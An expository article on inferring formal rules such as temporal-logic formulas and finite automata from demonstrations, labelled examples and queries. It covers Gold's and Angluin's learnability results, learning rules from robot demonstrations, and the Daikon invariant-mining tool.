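# Identifying Human Intentions as Formal Rules from Demonstrations and Queries

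## What it means to recover a rule from behaviour

Specification inference means recovering a formal rule from the behaviour of someone who follows it, or from that person's answers to questions. People follow many rules that they never state. For example, a cook washes the board between cutting chicken and making salad, and a driver never overtakes near a school. Such rules are hard to write in a formal language, particularly for people with no training in logic, but the same people can usually demonstrate what they want or judge whether an example of behaviour is acceptable. Research on the problem comes from grammatical inference (learning a grammar or a machine from example strings), software verification and robotics. Inference can fail in two ways. Several rules may fit everything the observer has seen, or the observer may choose a rule that fits but is not the one the person was following.

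### Treating an intention as a rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three senses of "intention": the plan to do something later, the further aim with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about whether one mental state explains all three. Rule inference doesn't need a theory of this, since it represents an intention as a condition that a stretch of behaviour either meets or fails.

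Some everyday intentions already have this form. The encyclopedia's examples include not being hit by a car on the walk home, having a drink with dinner or a dessert but not both, and reading a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio. In another of its examples, someone intends to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. The walk breaks the rule although the walker still holds the intention, so an observer who assumed the walker took the intended route would learn the wrong rule.

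*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) formally defines a trace as a sequence of states and actions of some fixed length, and a rule (a "specification" in the paper) as any set of such traces. Traces in the set are acceptable and have the value 1, while all others have the value 0. Requiring two rules at once means keeping only the traces that are in both sets.

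The main alternative to a rule is a reward function, which gives each situation a number and scores behaviour by adding the numbers up. In an example from the same paper, a reward was learned from demonstrations of "recharge and avoid lava" on a small grid. With a discount of 0.69, meaning that each later step counted 0.69 times as much as the one before, the highest-scoring path recharged and avoided lava. After one recharging tile was removed, the highest-scoring path under the same reward and discount ran through lava, which the rule "never touch lava" forbids on both grids. A different discount would have fixed this, but only after somebody noticed the problem.

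A yes-or-no rule leaves out degrees. "Run as fast as possible", for example, does not divide runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. As a partial solution, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that a runner whose only rule is "win the race" will still run fast if every moment on the track carries some chance of losing. That recovers the behaviour, but the rule still does not distinguish a narrow win from an easy one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to choices between goods that people cannot place on a single scale, and cites experiments in which people's preferences had such gaps. A rule can mark both options as acceptable, but it cannot record that they are incomparable rather than equally good.

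Vague aims pose a different problem, since nothing determines which driving satisfies "drive considerately" until somebody picks the basic facts that the rule may mention. Aims also change, whereas rule inference usually assumes a single rule that stays fixed while the data are collected. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human preferences as constantly drifting, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the extreme case of measuring one person's evaluations twice, 80 years apart.

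### A robot on a grid

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, put a robot on an eight-by-eight grid, in a version of a task from the 2017 paper. The robot can try to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 1/32 wind pushes it down regardless of which move it tried. Red squares are lava, blue squares are water, yellow squares are recharging tiles and brown squares are drying tiles. The robot must never touch lava, must eventually reach a recharging tile and, if it has touched water, must dry off before it recharges.

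The grid and the wind together form a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that specifies an environment's states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each action's possible outcomes. For example, "left" from an open square moves the robot to the square on the left with probability 31/32 and to the square below with probability 1/32. A policy gives the probability that the robot picks each action in each situation, which may depend on what has happened so far. An example of a policy is "When wet, head for the nearest drying tile; otherwise head for the nearest recharging tile."

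An observer can often skip the plain squares and record only a few propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the robot is on a water tile". A trace may then be as short as *water, drying, recharge*. The learner, whether a person or a program, also needs a rule class, the set of rules it considers. One such class contains every rule about the four colours that a finite automaton can express.

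A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a trace one event at a time. Each event either changes the machine's state or leaves it the same, and the machine accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. Three states are enough for "avoid lava and eventually recharge": *searching*, *charged* and *failed*. A recharging tile takes the machine from *searching* to *charged*. Lava takes it from any state to *failed*, which it can't leave. Water and drying tiles don't change the state, and *charged* is the only accepting state.

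The drying rule needs more memory, because the machine has to keep track of whether the robot is wet. Five states can do it:

| Current state | After lava | After water | After drying | After recharge | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, uncharged (start) | failed | wet, uncharged | no change | dry, charged | no |
| Wet, uncharged | failed | no change | dry, uncharged | failed | no |
| Dry, charged | failed | wet, charged | no change | no change | yes |
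| Wet, charged | failed | no change | dry, charged | failed | yes |
| Failed | no change | no change | no change | no change | no |

The three-state machine accepts the trace *water, recharge*, and the five-state machine rejects it. In _L*LM_, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) say that such a trace "distinguishes" the automata. The two machines agree on every run that never touches water.

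Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the other common notation. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next moment" and U for "until". *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) gives an example in which the string *ab* is acceptable and *aab* is not. The formula X b, meaning "the second letter is b", distinguishes them. The robot's first two rules are G(not lava) and F(recharge). The drying rule is G(water → ((not recharge U drying) or G(not recharge))). This means that whenever the robot touches water, it either stays off recharging tiles until it has dried or never recharges again.

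### Four kinds of data

A positive example is a trace that the learner knows to be acceptable, such as *water, drying, recharge*. Labelled examples are traces marked as either acceptable or unacceptable, so the learner may also find out that *water, recharge* is unacceptable.

A demonstration may fail to satisfy the rule even though the demonstrator is trying to satisfy it. The wind may blow the robot into lava, or the recording may stop halfway. In their 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore define a demonstrator's competence as the probability that the demonstrator's policy satisfies the rule. Demonstrations also have the advantage of taking place in a known MDP, so the learner can compare what the demonstrator did with what they could have done. For example, a detour to a drying tile when a recharging tile was close by is evidence for the drying rule that the learner could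 not get from the trace alone.

Recordings can be wrong because sensors fail and data go missing, as Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) point out in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*. Most methods assume that the recordings are right or that only their labels contain errors. For each recorded trace, Fahim et al.'s method generates the traces that differ from it in a few positions. It then searches for a small formula that fits at least one trace in each group.

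Queries let the learner choose what to find out. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given trace is acceptable. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed rule is the right one, and receives either a yes or a trace on which the rule is wrong. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does not use equivalence queries, because someone who cannot write a formula is unlikely to be able to certify one.

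In the main example, a service robot must follow every pickup with a delivery, with no second pickup in between. The learner keeps a list of all the formulas that fit the answers so far, finds a trace on which two of them disagree, and asks whether that trace follows the rule. For example, it asked about *pickup, pickup, deliver*, and the answer was no. Given a hint in plain words that a delivery should come after a pickup, the learner needed 16 labelled traces to eliminate every formula that differed in meaning from the right one. Without the hint, it needed 20. The "user" was a program that checked each trace against the true rule, so the answers contained no mistakes, whereas a real person would make some.

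### Identifiability, sample size and computing cost

A rule is identifiable if the available kind of data, with the stated assumptions, would distinguish it from every other rule in its class. Whether a rule is identifiable therefore depends heavily on the class. Infinitely many automata fit any finite set of labelled traces, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note in the 2024 paper, so a learner has to narrow the class or prefer small machines. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that some quite simple classes cannot be identified from positive examples alone, however many the learner sees.

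Even an identifiable rule may take an impractical amount of data to learn. Grammatical inference addresses this with the characteristic sample, a finite set of labelled traces from which a given learning method infers the correct rule. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (2021) states the usual requirement that the sample's size be at most polynomial in the size of the smallest automaton for the rule.

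Computation time is a separate obstacle, and it can remain when the data are plentiful. Mascle and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether some formula of at most a given size fits a set of labelled traces, in a version of LTL without "until" or "not". For most combinations of operators, this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input, and finding one would prove P = NP. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) proved in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* that the corresponding problem for automata is NP-complete even when the data are one run over a two-letter alphabet, with a verdict after every step.

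Roy and Huang's learner needed few labelled traces in tests, but its computation grew quickly with the size of the rule. They prove that the learner ends with a rule equivalent to the true one if the class contains such a rule and the learner compares every rival. In tests on 36 rules, every run that compared all rivals succeeded. For the 20 rules over unrestricted traces, a run used 16.2 labelled traces on average, ten of them drawn at random at the start. The average run took about a hundredth of a second for rules of two symbols and about eight seconds for rules of seven. When they raised the size limit by one more symbol, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The learner was also given the size of the true rule to within one symbol, which a real user would rarely know.

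### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

Two formulas can both fit all the data simply because they mean the same thing. In the 2017 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the drying rule looking backwards: whenever the robot recharges, if it has ever touched water, it has touched none since it last dried off. The forward-looking LTL formula accepts exactly the same traces, so no data could distinguish the two formulas, and there is no need to distinguish them.

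Other pairs of rules agree only because of the environment. One of Roy and Huang's environments is Taxi, a standard test in which a cab picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. In Taxi, "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, and deliver after that" accept the same possible runs, since delivery requires a pickup. Roy and Huang call such rules equivalent relative to the environment. A learner that asks only about possible runs cannot distinguish them. If the passenger could also arrive on foot, the two rules would no longer accept the same possible runs.

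The same thing happens to the robot, with worse consequences, if every lava tile is removed from its grid. No possible run then touches lava, so "recharge, and dry off first if wet" accepts exactly the same possible runs as the full rule, which also bans lava. No number of flawless demonstrations or membership queries about runs on that grid could tell the two rules apart. But on a new grid with lava, the weaker rule permits a path across it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this in the 2021 paper as a fundamental limitation of demonstrations, which only strong prior assumptions or outside information can overcome. One query about the trace *lava, recharge* would distinguish the rules, provided the learner may ask about runs that the grid cannot produce.

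Sometimes a learner can tell two rules apart only by seeing behaviour in a different environment. Research on inferring rewards has gone furthest on this problem. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate "representational" ambiguity, such as doubling every reward, which changes no behaviour in any environment, from "experimental" ambiguity, which a new environment can remove. In their maze, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. When the walls are rearranged, the agent goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows that y has value too. If the experimenter can design environments freely, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement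 learning* (2021) similarly concludes that behaviour in two environments is typically enough if they differ in the right way.

Those results concern numerical rewards and do not automatically apply to rules, but choosing the environment well matters for rules too. In the robot's grid, the lava has to lie on the shortest path to a recharging tile. Adding it in a far corner would achieve little, because a robot taking the shortest path would follow the same route with or without the lava rule.

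## Gold's theorem on learning from correct examples alone

People who demonstrate a rule show what it allows but rarely what it forbids. E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language identification in the limit* studies what a learner can achieve with an endless supply of such evidence. Gold was thinking partly of children, who hear many correct sentences but seldom hear an incorrect one identified as wrong.

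### An endless presentation

In Gold's model, a teacher picks a rule from a class that the learner knows. The teacher shows acceptable traces one at a time, without end, in any order and with any repetitions, but every acceptable trace must eventually appear. After each trace the learner guesses a rule, and the teacher gives no feedback. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses a correct rule and never changes that guess. A class is identifiable in the limit if a single learner succeeds on every rule in it, whatever order the teacher chooses. Identifiability is defined for classes because a learner that always guesses the same rule trivially learns that rule.

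*Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) gives an example with sets of whole numbers. The teacher shows 6, 18 and 60, and the learner guesses "multiples of 6". Then the teacher shows 14, and the learner switches to "even numbers". The next example, 1002, fits this guess. If the teacher was thinking of the even numbers, the learner has already succeeded, but it can't know this, because the next number might be 7. According to *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), a learner that has to stop and guarantee its answer is correct can learn only special classes of rules, in which no rule's set of examples lies strictly inside another's.

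Gold also considered labelled examples, where the teacher eventually shows every possible trace and says whether it is acceptable. The learner can then identify the right rule in any class that a program can list and check, including the class of all finite automata. It goes through the rules in a fixed order and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong rule that comes before the right one disagrees with it about some trace, so the learner rules it out once that trace appears.

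With only positive examples, the same procedure can settle on a wrong rule and never leave it. If a rule earlier in the list accepts everything the right rule accepts and more, no acceptable trace will ever contradict it, as *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains.

### "At most k touches" and "no limit"

Suppose the user limits how often the robot on the grid may touch water. The rule class contains the rule "touch water at most *k* times" for every *k* from zero upwards. For simplicity, the learner records only the number of touches in each run, so a trace is a single number.

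This class is identifiable because the learner can guess that the limit is the largest number of touches it has seen in a single run. If the true limit is three, a run with three touches must eventually appear and a run with more never will, so the guess reaches "at most 3" and stays there.

Now add one more rule to the class, "no limit". The same learner fails on it, since it keeps raising its guess forever. To see that every other learner fails somewhere too, suppose that one succeeded on the whole enlarged class. A hostile teacher could then proceed as follows:

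1. Show runs with no touches, over and over. Continued forever, this would be a proper presentation of "at most 0", so the learner has to guess "at most 0" at some point.
2. As soon as it does, switch to runs with one touch. The learner has now seen both zero and one, so continuing forever would be a proper presentation of "at most 1", and the learner has to guess that eventually.
3. Switch to runs with two touches, wait for "at most 2", and go on in the same way through all the numbers.

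Every number appears in the resulting sequence, so it is a proper presentation of "no limit". Yet the learner guesses "at most 0", "at most 1", "at most 2" and so on, and never settles. This contradicts the assumption that it succeeds on "no limit", so no such learner exists.

Recording other events as well doesn't help the learner. At stage *k*, the teacher then goes through a list of all runs with at most *k* touches in order, showing at least the first *k*. More computing power wouldn't help either, because the argument doesn't depend on how the learner arrives at its guesses.

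Shafer proves the theorem differently, using a lemma that Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975. If a learner succeeds on "no limit", there is a finite sequence of runs after which no further run can change its guess. Say the largest number of touches in any of those runs is 17. A user whose limit is 17 might begin with exactly those runs. The learner would conclude that there was no limit, and no later run from this user could correct it, because all of the user's runs are also acceptable under "no limit". The robot would then treat touching water an eighteenth time as acceptable.

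If each run is labeled acceptable or unacceptable, the learner can eventually identify the correct rule. It guesses "no limit" until it sees an unacceptable run, and from then on guesses that the limit is one less than the smallest unacceptable number seen so far.

### Temporal logic over finite traces

Gold's theorem covers any class that contains every finite set of traces and at least one infinite set. The rules that LTL can express over finite traces form such a class. On a finite trace, "X p" requires that there is a next moment and that p holds then, so "not X true" holds only at the last moment. If each name stands for "this proposition and no other", the formula

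water and X(drying and X(recharge and not X true))

accepts the trace *water, drying, recharge* and nothing else. A similar formula exists for any single trace, and joining finitely many of them with "or" gives a formula for any finite set. F(recharge), meanwhile, accepts infinitely many traces. No learner can therefore identify every LTL rule from positive traces, and the same goes for finite automata, which can also accept any finite set.

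Removing some of the operators may not help, because the troublesome class needs only F, X, "and" and "not". The formula for "touch water at most once" is "not F(water and X F water)", and each further touch allowed adds one more "water and X F" inside the brackets. The formula for "no limit" is "true".

Capping the length of the formula helps. A fixed set of propositions gives only finitely many formulas under the cap, and every finite class is identifiable in the limit. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that even a finite class may have no fixed number of examples after which the guess is sure to be right. If the only rules are "never touch water" and "no limit", the learner can guess "never touch water" until it sees a run that touches water. But a user with no limit could avoid water for any number of runs before that happens.

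### Tell-tale sets and finite thickness

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes are identifiable from positive examples. She defined a tell-tale for a rule as a finite set of traces that the rule accepts but no strictly narrower rule in the class accepts in full. A run with three touches is a tell-tale for "at most 3", since every lower limit excludes it. "No limit" has no tell-tale in the enlarged class, because for any finite set of runs, the rule that sets the limit at the set's largest number of touches accepts them all.

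Angluin proved that a program can identify a class if and only if every rule has a tell-tale and some program can list the members of each rule's tell-tale, even if it never indicates that a list is complete. The learner goes down its list of rules and guesses the first one that accepts every example seen so far and whose tell-tale members listed so far have all appeared. This keeps the learner from settling on a rule that is too permissive, because once a rule's whole tell-tale has appeared, the true rule can't be narrower than that rule.

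| Rule class | Identifiable from positive examples? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "At most *k* touches", for every *k* | Yes | A run with *k* touches is a tell-tale |
| The same, plus "no limit" | No | "No limit" has no tell-tale |
| "Any number of touches except *n*", for every *n* | Yes | No rule lies inside another |
| The same, plus "no limit" | No | Any finite set of runs also fits a narrower rule |
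| All formulas up to a fixed length | Yes | The class is finite |

In the third class, the learner guesses the smallest number it hasn't seen. It succeeds because it knows the user objects to exactly one number. If the user might also object to none, the learner can no longer tell a forbidden number from one that hasn't come up yet.

Angluin also gave a simpler condition, finite thickness, which is sufficient for identifiability but not necessary. A class has finite thickness if each trace satisfies only finitely many of its rules, so a single example leaves finitely many candidates. The water limits lack this property, because a trace with no water satisfies all of them, but they are still identifiable.

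A small change to the definition of pattern languages can make the class impossible to identify from correct examples alone. A pattern is a string of letters and variables, such as *xax*, and a string fits the pattern if you can produce it by replacing each variable with a non-empty string. Both *bab* and *abaab* fit *xax*. A pattern can't be longer than a string that fits it, so only finitely many patterns fit any given string, apart from renaming the variables, and this makes the class identifiable. If variables may also be replaced with the empty string, arbitrarily long patterns can fit a short string. Daniel Reidenbach proved that this version of the class is not identifiable for alphabets of several sizes.

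If a class has finite thickness, rules of the form "satisfy at least one of these *k* rules" are also identifiable for any fixed *k*, so a designer can allow such combinations. With no bound on *k*, this can fail. For example, a class containing a rule that allows every trace and a separate rule for each single trace has finite thickness, but joining any number of its rules with "or" yields every finite set of traces, and Gold's theorem applies again.

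These conditions explain why learners tend to use small rule classes and guess the narrowest rule that fits the examples. A learner can correct a guess that is too narrow when an acceptable trace falls outside it, but positive examples never contradict a guess that is too broad. Linguists call guessing the narrowest fitting rule the subset principle. The same choice arises in practical tools such as Daikon, which looks for conditions that held in every recorded program run.

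Under this policy, a user who has no limit but has never needed more than three touches will end up with a limit of three, which is a misattributed rule, though a cautious one. A program also cannot always follow the policy. Lange and colleagues describe a class that is identifiable, and even has finite thickness, for which every successful program must sometimes guess too broadly.

### What a cooperative teacher changes

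The hostile teacher in Gold's proof is a worst case, but people who demonstrate a task usually want the learner to understand it. Lange and colleagues discuss a model in which the teacher picks a finite set of good examples for each rule. The learner must identify the rule from these examples and give the same answer if the teacher adds more acceptable traces.

That last condition rules out codes, such as showing exactly 17 examples to convey the seventeenth rule on the list. A person and a robot could agree on a code like this, for example that showing the same run twice means "this is the limit", but the robot would then misread anyone who repeated a run by accident.

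A cooperative teacher can't overcome Gold's theorem without a code. Suppose none of the good examples for "no limit" has more than 17 touches. A teacher whose rule is "at most 17" could show those runs along with the good examples for that limit, and the learner would have to answer both "no limit" and "at most 17" for the same set. Every class of rules that a teacher can convey with good examples is already identifiable in Gold's sense, but some identifiable classes can't be conveyed this way.

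A good teacher does reduce the amount of data a learner needs. To learn a pattern, the learner can keep only the shortest strings it has seen and compare them column by column. It writes down the letter in each column where all the strings agree and a variable in the others, using the same variable for identical columns. From *aaa* and *bab* it gets *xax*. Four well-chosen strings are enough to learn any pattern with seven variables over a two-letter alphabet.

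A characteristic set is a finite set of acceptable traces such that any rule in the class that accepts all of them also accepts everything the true rule does. The true rule is therefore the narrowest rule in the class that accepts the whole set. This is a stronger condition than being a tell-tale, which excludes only rules narrower than the true one and may leave rules that partly overlap with it.

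When the teacher may label traces, every finite automaton has a characteristic sample. For example, to build one for the five-state machine for "avoid lava, recharge, and dry off first if wet", the teacher first chooses a short trace leading to each state: the empty trace, *water*, *recharge*, *recharge, water* and *lava*. The teacher then chooses continuations that distinguish the states. *Recharge* separates dry from wet, for instance, because the machine accepts it after the empty trace and rejects it after *water*. Three continuations are enough: the empty continuation, *recharge*, and *drying, recharge*.

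The teacher then takes the five short traces and every one-event extension of them, appends each continuation to each of these, and labels the results. Removing duplicates leaves 53 labelled traces. The labels show that the machine has at least five states, and they show where each event leads from each state, so only one machine with five states or fewer fits. A random set of 53 traces could easily miss one of the comparisons.

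### Finding the smallest automaton

The sample just described works for a learner that prefers small machines. This preference is useless when the learner sees only positive examples, because a machine with a single accepting state accepts every trace and no machine is smaller. The learner would therefore favour the most permissive rule, contrary to the subset principle, which favours the least permissive one.

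Labelled examples make the search for a small machine meaningful, but the search can be very hard. In *Complexity of automaton identification from given data* (1978), Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton that fits an arbitrary set of labelled traces is NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete problems mentioned earlier. If the data contain a characteristic sample like the one above, a learner can work out the states and their transitions in polynomial time. The choice of examples therefore affects how hard it is to find an automaton, as well as which one the learner finds.

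A polynomial limit on the time per guess is a weak requirement. Lange and colleagues show that every identifiable class has a learner that meets it. This learner runs a slower one for a limited number of steps and repeats the slower learner's latest finished guess, which only delays success. But if each guess must also fit all the data, no polynomial-time learner working from labelled strings can learn patterns unless P = NP. The column method above is fast partly because it ignores the longer strings, and its guesses sometimes fail to fit them.

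### Random examples and probabilistic automata

In Gold's model, a learner can never treat the absence of a behaviour as evidence against it, though people do this all the time. Shafer gives the example of a colleague who has pasta or soup for lunch every day and never salad. After a year, most people would expect no salad tomorrow. Children may do something similar when they stop saying "goed", since they hear "went" constantly and "goed" almost never.

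Frequencies become informative if the learner knows something about the random process that generates the examples. Suppose that a user with no limit lets the robot touch water again with probability 1/2 each time. One run in 16 would then have more than three touches. The chance of seeing no such run in 100 would be (15/16)^100, or about 0.0016, so 100 runs with at most three touches each would be strong evidence of a limit. But if the probability were 1/10, only one run in 10,000 would have more than three touches, so 100 runs without one would be only weak evidence of a limit.

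Learning therefore depends on the assumption about the process that generates the examples, and random sampling alone is not enough. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, consider examples drawn independently at random and prove that if a class is not identifiable in Gold's sense, no learner can guarantee that its error falls to zero at any particular rate.

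A common assumption is that a probabilistic automaton generates the traces. This is a finite automaton with a probability for each event in each state and a probability of stopping in each accepting state. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities along its path, and the rule is the set of traces with nonzero probability. As the number of observed traces grows, their frequencies approach the automaton's probabilities.

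In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn such automata from demonstrations of robot tasks. In their running example, an underwater vehicle must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish while avoiding coral. The learner arranges the demonstrations in a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge, and counts how many pass through each point. It then merges points that are followed by similar behaviour. ALERGIA, a standard algorithm, uses a statistical test on the counts to decide which points to merge. Merging lets the learner generalise beyond the demonstrations, but it can also make the learner generalise too far. If runs continue in much the same way after one touch of water as after two, the learner may merge those points into a loop that permits any number of touches.

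To prevent dangerous merges, Watanabe and colleagues have someone write a safety rule in LTL beforehand, such as "after entering coral, leave it at the next step". The rule supplies possibly infinitely many negative examples that nobody has to demonstrate. It can be applied after learning, by deleting the automaton's unsafe transitions, but this distorts the remaining probabilities, which are meant to reflect the user's preferences. It can instead be applied during learning, by running the safety rule's own automaton alongside the tree and merging two points only if that automaton is in the same state at both. If no demonstration breaks the safety rule, the learned automaton provably accepts no trace that breaks it.

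The proof doesn't cover the rest of the task, where the learned automaton may still be broader or narrower than the user intended. The method also relies on someone writing down the most important prohibitions, which are often the rules an observer most wants to discover. Even a perfect estimate of the probabilities would leave some ambiguity, since a path the demonstrator never takes may be forbidden or merely inconvenient.

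### Acceptable behaviour without the rule

A robot may not need to know the rule if it can reliably produce new behaviour that satisfies it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's hostile teacher and endless positive examples but change the learner's task. After each example, the learner must produce a trace it hasn't seen, and it succeeds if all of these traces are acceptable from some point on. They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every class whose rules can be listed, provided each rule accepts infinitely many traces.

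The water rules show why this is easier. If traces also record moves over dry squares, each limit allows infinitely many runs. Once the learner has seen a run with two touches, it can produce endless new runs by varying the dry part of the route while touching water at most twice. All these runs are acceptable whether the rule allows two touches, 17 or any number.

Other classes have no such obviously safe choice, and for them the algorithm uses the order of the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule critical if it fits the examples so far and lies inside every earlier rule on the list that also fits. Two facts make this useful:

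- Critical rules are nested, with each later one inside the earlier ones.
- The true rule eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier rule that doesn't contain it must exclude some acceptable trace, and that trace appears sooner or later.

After *t* examples, the learner finds the last critical rule among the first *t* on the list and produces a new trace from it. From some point on, that rule is either the true one or a narrower one, so the new trace is acceptable. The learner never finds out which, or whether it has reached that point. Mistakes made before then could matter a great deal for a robot near lava. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) cites later work by Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold that bounds the number of mistakes, logarithmically for finite classes.

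The learner may also produce only a small part of what the rule allows. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) recounts how Kleinberg and Wei began to measure this in 2025. They ordered the acceptable traces by importance and asked what fraction of the early ones the learner eventually produces. Their first algorithm guaranteed at least 1/8. They later raised this to 1/2, which is the best possible in general because the teacher can show about half of the traces before the learner produces them.

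In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) use a stricter measure that also counts large gaps in particular regions of the acceptable traces. On this measure, the guarantee falls to zero for some classes. When traces have two or more coordinates, a learner that does as well as possible for one candidate rule may have to do worse for another.

None of these results lets the learner judge a run that someone else proposes. A robot that generates safe routes with two touches still can't determine whether a route with five would be acceptable, and it has no rule to give a colleague or an inspector.

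Charikar and colleagues relax Gold's task in a way that stays closer to identifying the rule. They let the learner name *k* rules at a time and require only that, from some point on, the right one is always among them. They prove that this is possible exactly when the class of rules can be split into *k* classes that are each identifiable in Gold's sense. For the water rules, it is enough to guess both "no limit" and a limit equal to the largest number of touches seen so far. The learner can't choose between these two guesses from positive examples, but the user could tell it whether there is a limit. Angluin's later algorithm L* relies on answers to questions rather than on examples alone.

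## Daikon and the mining of rules that were never broken

The tool Daikon infers a program's unwritten rules from recordings of its runs. Programmers rely on many conditions they never write down, and a colleague who later changes the code can easily break one. An invariant is a condition that holds every time execution reaches a certain point, such as "this list is sorted whenever a search begins". Daikon has only positive examples, runs that presumably went right, so Gold's theorem limits what it could learn from a rich rule class. It therefore uses a class of simple conditions that it can check one by one.

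### Templates and the chance test

Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, tried Daikon on a textbook program that adds up an array B of N numbers and stores the total in S. Daikon works in five steps:

1. It adds code to the program that records the value of every variable at chosen points, such as the start and end of each procedure.
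2. It fills in templates such as "x is constant", "x lies between a and b" and "x < y" with the program's variables. It also uses expressions derived from them, such as the length or the sum of an array.
3. It checks each candidate against the recorded values and discards it at the first violation.
4. It removes survivors that follow from other survivors. If x > y has survived, x ≥ y adds nothing.
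5. It removes survivors that could easily be coincidences.

By 2007 Daikon had 75 templates, and skipping redundant candidates had cut the number it needed to check by 99% (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, 2007).

After the third step, joining the surviving candidates with "and" gives the narrowest rule the templates can express that fits every run. Daikon follows the subset principle up to that point. The fifth step then broadens the rule by dropping conditions that have too little support.

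If x has r equally likely values, one of which is 0, the chance that s independent samples contain no 0 is (1 − 1/r)^s. Daikon reports the candidate invariant "x is never 0" only if this chance is below a threshold that the user sets. With ten values and a threshold of 1%, Daikon needs at least 44 samples to report the invariant, since 0.9^43 is about 0.0108 and 0.9^44 is about 0.0097.

In a longer paper with the same title, Ernst and colleagues (2001) recommend a threshold much lower than 1% for real use. Daikon may check millions of candidates, so at 1% it could report thousands of coincidences. A threshold of one in a million would require 132 samples in the example above.

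The samples also have to be independent, and in the 1999 experiment they weren't. The researchers ran the summing program on 100 random arrays with elements between −100 and 100. Daikon reported that the first element was never 0 at the top of the loop, but did not report this at the start of the program, where the first element is the same. The first elements in the data ranged from −99 to 96, which is 196 possible values, so by the formula 100 arrays would miss 0 about 60% of the time. But execution passed the top of the loop 1,107 times, and Daikon treated each pass as a separate sample. It in effect counted each array about eleven times, which lowered the probability to (195/196)^1107, or about 0.3%. Ernst and colleagues later changed Daikon to count a value only once until the program sets the variable again.

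### Regularities that come from the tests

Daikon recovered all the textbook's conditions for the summing program, including S = sum(B) at the end. It also reported that N was always between 7 and 13, because the researchers had generated only arrays of those lengths. When they drew 100 arrays from a different distribution, with lengths up to 35, Daikon instead reported N ≥ 0 at the start of the program.

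More arrays of the original kind would not have helped. If a fraction p of runs violates a candidate, the chance that it survives s independent runs is (1 − p)^s. When p is above zero, this chance approaches zero as s grows. But no array with between 7 and 13 elements can violate "N is between 7 and 13", so p is zero and the candidate survives every run. The chance test doesn't catch the error either. It compares the data with values drawn uniformly at random, and a low result is evidence that the pattern has a cause other than chance, but that cause may be either the programmer's rule or the tester's choice of inputs. The 2001 paper states that the threshold does not measure how likely an invariant is to be correct. The same caution applies when researchers use a chance test on where people place objects.

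In the 2007 paper, Daikon examined a stack, a data structure in which a program adds and removes items at one end. It reported that no item on the stack was ever null (Java's marker for "no object"). The stack accepts null, but the tests never put one there. Ernst and colleagues consider such reports useful because they expose gaps in the tests, but "never store null" is a misattributed rule if it is read as what the stack's author wanted.

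The opposite error occurs when a faulty run eliminates a genuine rule. In another of the 1999 experiments, programmers were extending an undocumented 563-line program that replaces text. They expected one position marker to always be strictly smaller than another at a certain point, but Daikon reported only "smaller or equal". When they looked up the runs where the markers were equal, they found that the program had written past the end of an array in some of them. Apparently nobody had noticed this bug, despite a suite of 5,542 test cases. The strict rule held in the other runs, but a learner that discards a candidate at the first violation can't report the rule until somebody removes the faulty runs.

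### Can people pick out the incorrect invariants?

Daikon's output can mix rules of the program with accidents of the tests, so somebody has to sort it. An earlier study had found this fairly easy for people who also had an automatic checker. Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, tested 30 students at two South Korean universities who had no such checker. Each student received one of three Java classes (a stack, a matrix or a polynomial) with 84 to 127 invariants that Daikon had inferred from 1,000 random tests. The students first spent 20 to 25 minutes writing five invariants themselves to get to know the code. They then had 35 to 60 minutes to mark Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect.

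To determine which invariants were correct, the researchers tried to break each one with 100,000 random tests and with a second test program that ran for 24 hours. Three of the researchers then examined the unbroken invariants by hand. Between 17% and 35% of the invariants were incorrect. Depending on the class and the university, students on average misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones.

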